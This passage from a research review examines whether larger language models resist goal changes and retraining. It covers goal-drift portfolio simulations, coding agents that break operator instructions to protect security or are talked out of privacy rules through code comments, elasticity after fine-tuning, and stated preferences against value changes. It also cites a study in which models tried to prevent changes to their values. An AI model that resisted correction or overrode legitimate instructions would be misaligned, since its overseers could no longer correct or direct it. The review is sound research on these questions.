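The split between developers suggests that training is responsible. Two models from one company are not independent evidence, since they probably share much of their data and post-training, but we would expect them to behave alike if the company's methods were the cause. Developers do adjust how literally their models take instructions. According to the release notes for Claude Opus 4.7, as reported secondhand by the blog rentierdigital, the model would follow instructions more literally and stop silently extending one instruction to other cases. Users then complained of the reverse problem, with assistants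 refusing to edit code at all when told not to augment it.

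## Whether larger models resist new goals and changes to their values

Altered proverbs, riddles and contract clauses test whether a model follows an instruction about one piece of work. A broader worry is that capable models may become hard to redirect at all. Researchers have studied this in three ways:

- **Goals in the prompt.** They give a model an unusual aim and check whether it adopts the aim and keeps to it over many steps. The model's parameters stay the same.
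- **Retraining.** They train a model on new examples, which changes its parameters, and measure how much its behaviour changes and how long the change lasts.
- **Stated preferences.** They ask a model to choose between possible futures, including some in which its own preferences are different.

Each kind of resistance needs its own evidence. A model that ignores a new goal in its prompt may still change easily in training, because training adjusts its parameters whether or not it would have followed an instruction. A model that returns to old behaviour after retraining may have no preference about how it behaves. A model that picks "keep my present values" in a multiple-choice test has no means of stopping its developers from changing them.

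### Keeping to a goal under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models act as portfolio managers at a fictional firm, Apex Capital. The system prompt set a goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Over 30 simulated quarters, the models received news articles and emails containing arguments for the opposite goal, but no orders to change goals. Each stock suited only one goal, so a model's purchases showed which goal it was following.

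The researchers call a departure from the assigned goal "goal drift". Their main score is the share of the budget a model put into the right stocks without the pressure, minus the share with the pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2, and the maximum is 1.

When the goal was profit and the prompt only stated it, the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored above 0.9. The less capable Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. When the goal was to cut emissions, all four scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A firmer prompt, which called the goal the model's "one and only goal", reduced drift in every model, and most in the two more capable models.

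High drift in this test means a model gave up its goal too easily, which is the opposite of stubbornness. The capable models were easier to talk out of a vaguely stated goal, and they also responded more when the goal was stated firmly.

### Switching to a different goal

In a second version of the simulation, the prompt told the models to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end, then return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps, though in the hardest cases it held on to a few it should have sold.

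To find out why the others failed, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. They then kept the phase but replaced the model's own past replies with repeated nonsense sentences. The models drifted more the longer this went on, and those that had drifted most before tended to drift most again. This suggests that models copy the pattern of their earlier replies, as Camassa and Shiller found with the inserted "EU" answers. The evidence is tentative because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

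Newer models drifted less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the simulation with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. All of them almost always kept to the profit goal for 30 steps under the original pressure and with a firm prompt.

In the most direct test of resistance to a new goal, the researchers let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B consistently kept seeking profit, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking, while Claude with thinking usually switched. The researchers did not announce the change, so the models that kept seeking profit may not have noticed it.

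Another experiment in the same study makes it unlikely that Claude was averse to the new goal. The system prompt asked for profit and a user message immediately after it asked for lower emissions, so the model had no record of trading for profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently followed the user, whereas it had failed to adopt the emissions goal with 15 steps of its own trades in its context.

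Some failures came after a model had clearly recognised the new goal. In one test, newer models took over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini ten steps after the goal should have changed from emissions to profit. Most put each new budget into profitable stocks but did not sell the environmental ones they had inherited, despite an instruction to use the whole budget. Menon and colleagues note that these models had recovered fully in other settings, so the cases come close to entrenchment. After the longest emissions phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently completed the switch within ten steps.

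The models showed little resistance even to a goal most people would find objectionable. In a simulated emergency room, they were told to treat insured patients before uninsured ones, regardless of condition. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and the administration sent messages urging the models to treat the sickest first. Most of the recent models kept to the assigned order.

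These studies are weak evidence about the effect of size because they compare a few commercial models whose training also differs. The closest thing to a size series is GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1. Both held their goals under pressure and switched when told to, which shows that a model can be both steady and flexible. Menon and colleagues warn that an agent that never drifts from its goal might also lack corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction), but the GPT-5 models showed no sign of that trade-off.

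### Instructions that oppose a model's values

Trained preferences had a clearer effect in a study of programming. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 a standing instruction and then 12 programming requests in a row. Some instructions favoured security or privacy, and others went against them, for example by requiring passwords in the source code for testing or user records without anonymisation. The code included comments with arguments against the standing instruction.

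GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 broke instructions that opposed security or privacy far more often than instructions that supported them. In one experiment, GPT-5 mini was instructed to skip a repeated security check to save time. It complied at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking the instruction in every run. Grok, by contrast, stopped anonymising records after comments argued that anonymisation was hurting accuracy.

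A person might also have wavered, because some of the comments claimed to come from a security reviewer or cited legal demands, which could reasonably suggest that the instruction was out of date. Habit is another possible cause, since checking credentials and keeping passwords out of code are standard practice as well as values. The study did not compare models of different sizes. Like AlShikh's study of silent changes to business documents, it also cannot separate a model's values from its usual way of working.

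### Elasticity

An instruction doesn't change a model's parameters, so none of this shows how models respond to retraining. The best-known argument that larger models resist retraining comes from Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They propose that models are elastic, meaning that they tend to keep the behaviour they learned in pretraining and to revert towards it after developers have changed it.

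Their theory measures behaviour by data compression. A program that predicts a text well can store it in little space, because a word it gives probability $p$ takes up $-\log_2 p$ bits. A word with probability one half takes one bit, and one with probability one eighth takes three. The compression rate is the length of the stored text divided by its original length. A low rate on a collection of text means the model predicts that kind of text well.

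Suppose a model has learned from a huge pretraining collection $D_1$ and a much smaller alignment collection $D_2$, which teaches it to be safe, for example. Ji and colleagues ask what happens when a little conflicting data arrives. Leaving out constant factors, they derive

$$\frac{\text{worsening on } D_2}{\text{worsening on } D_1} \approx \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

where the bars stand for the amount of data. If there is a thousand times as much pretraining text as alignment text, the disturbance damages the alignment roughly a thousand times as much. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where a pull stretches the weak spring much more than the stiff one. The derivation treats a model as if it compressed all the data together, whereas real training takes the collections one after another, so it needs experimental support.

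In the first experiment, on resistance, the researchers fine-tuned three Llama models with 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters, saved a copy of each at three points during training, and collected replies from every copy. They then trained earlier copies on replies from later ones, which moves a model forward, and later copies on replies from earlier ones, which moves it back. Training error was lower for the backward step in all 27 comparisons, across three datasets. On one dataset, the errors for Llama2-7B were 0.159 going back and 0.202 going forward.

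Ji and colleagues conclude that models return towards pretraining more easily than they move away from it. But the tests of the two directions used different texts, and the earlier copies' replies may have been easier to predict. The experiment also does not suggest that resistance grows with size, since the gap between the two directions was wider for Llama2-13B than for Llama2-7B in only four of nine comparisons.

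In their second experiment, on rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. The models trained on the most positive examples lost the positive behaviour fastest. The decline then slowed, which they interpret as the models returning close to their pretrained behaviour and resisting further change.

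They repeated this with Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger the model, the faster its score fell at first and the more slowly it fell afterwards. TinyLlama showed the same trend with more pretraining data, in copies saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens.

This is evidence that scale has an effect, though it comes from only three model sizes, all small by current standards. It is weaker evidence that larger models resist change. They changed more than the smaller models after a few hundred new examples, which could equally mean that they learned the new behaviour faster. The claim about resistance depends on the later slowdown, which may have happened because their scores had already fallen a long way and had little room left to fall.

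Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes a particular statistical form for the data and that they did not test elasticity across a full course of pretraining and alignment. They also leave to future work a quantitative analysis of whether elasticity increases with the number of parameters, a more cautious position than their abstract suggests.

### Rebound in both directions

A follow-up, *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, May 2026), found that further training removes bad behaviour as easily as good behaviour. The researchers trained base models to be safe and then trained them on unsafe replies. They also did the reverse, training models first on data that made them misbehave broadly and then on harmless replies. In both cases the models quickly returned to their original behaviour, however long the first stage had lasted.

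Huang and colleagues explain this with two forces. The driving force measures how much more the new training data resemble the model's good replies than its bad ones. The rebound force depends on how the model behaves already. In the simplest version of the theory, it is

$$-s\,c_{+} + (1-s)\,c_{-}$$

where $s$ is the probability of a good reply. The quantity $c_{+}$ measures how concentrated the good replies are on a few words, and $c_{-}$ does the same for the bad ones. Each is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next words.

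Suppose a model gives good replies 90% of the time. If all its good replies begin with the same word, then $c_{+}=1$. If they begin with ten different words equally often, then $c_{+}=0.1$. With $c_{-}=0.1$ in both cases, the rebound force is −0.89 for the model with one opening word and −0.08 for the model with ten, so the first model's good behaviour is much easier to undo.

When the new data match what the model already does, the two forces cancel and the model doesn't change. The formula doesn't refer to pretraining, so recent behaviour can be fragile even if the model has no special tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour. The theory applies to both good and bad behaviour.

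In the experiments, as predicted, models that had learned safety from replies in a fixed template lost it faster than models that had learned from varied replies, even when the later training was unrelated to safety.

The researchers also trained models in one direction, reversed the training until their scores were back near the original level, and then repeated the first training. The longer the first training had lasted, the faster the models relearned it. This is hard to explain by a pull towards pretraining alone, and it means two models can score the same on a behavioural test even though one would need much less training to change.

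Huang and colleagues did not measure the forces directly, which is impractical in models of this size. Their theory covers only supervised fine-tuning with limited data. They tested models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, but the models came from different families, so the study provides no evidence about the effect of scale.

### Very long pretraining

Ji and colleagues found that more pretraining data strengthened the rebound. More data can also make fine-tuning less successful. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave the same instruction training to copies of the open model OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining. The copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was a better base model than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After instruction training, however, it did up to 3% worse on a test of following instructions, and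 it also did worse on general reasoning questions.

Experiments by Springer and colleagues suggest that longer pretraining makes a model more fragile rather than more resistant to change. When they added random noise to the parameters of much smaller models, the same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. A fine-tuning update of a given strength also destroyed more of what those models already knew. Smaller updates caused less damage but sometimes taught the model less.

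*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) likewise describes models with very long pretraining as quicker to learn new features and to forget old ones. It attributes this to the usual practice of shrinking the updates as pretraining goes on. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports less damage when training moves gradually from pretraining text to instructions, or keeps mixing in some of the old text.

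The problem did not appear in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters, which were also trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Size may protect a model, or the larger model may not have trained for long enough. The problem began in the smaller model at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, while the larger one had reached only about 430. Llama-3-8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, is at about 1,900. Nobody has established that this ratio determines when the problem begins, but if it does, models in everyday use could be close to that point.

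Networks can also lose the ability to learn, which is called loss of plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models on eight languages in rotation and, after each full round, tested how efficiently a copy could learn Vietnamese. A model with 5 million parameters began to get worse at this after the first round, and one with 83 million only after the seventh. Larger models kept their ability to learn for longer, though the delay grew more slowly than their size. However, the largest model had only 314 million parameters, and learning Vietnamese is very different from acquiring new values.

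### What models say about changing their values

The most direct claim that larger models object to having their values changed rests on what models say they prefer. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic had language models write large sets of test questions, and found that larger models more often said they wanted to preserve their goals. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues developed a more systematic measure in *Utility Engineering* (2025).

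They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two events at a time, in both orders, and asked which it would prefer. From many such choices they estimated a utility for each event, a number that is higher the more the model favours it. Their formula allows for inconsistent answers by giving every event $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$:

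$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If $x$'s average utility is one unit higher than $y$'s and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

To measure corrigibility, the researchers took pairs of events and, for each pair, described a future in which the model's preference between the two had flipped. The severity of a flip is how much the two events currently differ in utility for the model. The researchers then had the model compare these futures with the other events, which gave each future a utility. The corrigibility score is the correlation between the severity of a flip and the utility of the future containing it.

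Suppose a model assigns utilities of 0.5, 0 and −0.8 to preference flips with severities of 0.2, 1 and 2. The correlation between severity and utility is strongly negative, because the model ranks a future lower the more its preferences would change. In the study, this score fell as models became larger. A model with a low score likes large changes less than small ones, but it does not necessarily dislike every change.

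Part of the fall may come from models answering more consistently rather than from a change in attitude. Mazeika and colleagues found that smaller models' choices were less coherent. For instance, they more often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that answers almost at random will have a correlation near zero whatever its attitude to change. If two models dislike severe flips equally, the more consistent one will therefore have a more negative correlation.

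Mazeika and colleagues state that their results do not show current models actively resisting changes to their values. Another of their results supports this caution. Training a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly reduced its political bias, and the change carried over to new situations.

Arike and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to. This is evidence of active resistance, but it comes from the models' behaviour during a test, and a corrigibility score could not have established it.

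### Doubts about stability

The preferences models show in such tests can depend heavily on wording. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated a study in which GPT-4o seemed less willing than reasoning models to sacrifice one person to save several. After the researchers reworded the prompts, GPT-4o favoured the sacrifice 99% to 100% of the time, as the reasoning models did. This is a strong reason to doubt tests that use a single prompt, but a weaker reason to doubt *Utility Engineering*, which combined answers to several framings.

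The basic method has also held up when repeated. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven newer models and correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. This supports the claim that models answer this type of question consistently, but it does not show that the answers guide their behavior. The paper's subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap".

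Other kinds of question can give less consistent results. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers. These were judgements about someone else's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about a model's own.

Even a consistent preference may be easy to change. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had been trained differently but had the same preference. How often an intervention flipped that preference depended partly on what the model had learned in an earlier stage of training. A model's current answers therefore don't fully predict how it would respond to retraining.

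### Is this the same as falling back on a familiar answer?

Some failures to follow goals in the prompt probably share a cause with failures on familiar problems. A model that has bought profitable stocks for 15 quarters and keeps buying them is continuing the text in the most predictable way. But that pattern comes from the conversation, not from training.

A habit that is hard to override with an instruction may still be easy to train away. Entrenchment requires an instruction, and fine-tuning on examples need not contain one. Retraining can also weaken the model's tendency to give the familiar answer, whereas a prompt has to overcome it. The paired training for *Baba Is You* needed only a few hundred examples to work.

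Elasticity resembles the argument about strong priors, since in both the amount of pretraining text gives old behaviour an advantage. To test for a common cause, researchers could measure the fallback rate, the corrigibility score and the number of examples needed for retraining for each model size in one family. If strong priors caused all three results, the models with the highest fallback rates should also need the most retraining and have the lowest corrigibility scores.

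### Why some values should be hard to change

Developers want some values to be hard to change. Many companies fine-tune models for their own purposes, and even harmless data can weaken a model's refusal of dangerous requests. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 3,000 ordinary examples, chosen because they called for the largest changes to the parameters. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 2.1% to 18.4%. With 3,000 examples that called for moderate changes, it rose only to 5.8%.

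Ji and colleagues warn that models whose parameters anyone can download would become much easier to misuse if their safety training could be reversed with little effort. The coding experiments show a similar danger without retraining. Someone who can add comments to a company's code could invent a security rule to stop an agent from following legitimate instructions, or persuade it to stop protecting users' privacy.

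However, developers also make mistakes and need to correct them. A training method that makes honesty hard to remove could also make a mistaken value hard to correct, because an update to the parameters has the same effect whoever makes it. Controls on who may retrain a model can protect its values without making them permanent, but they do not help once the parameters are public.

Protecting old behaviour can also make a model worse at learning new tasks. Bach and colleagues found that models trained on the examples calling for the smallest changes preserved safety best, but scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the new tasks than models trained on the moderate examples.
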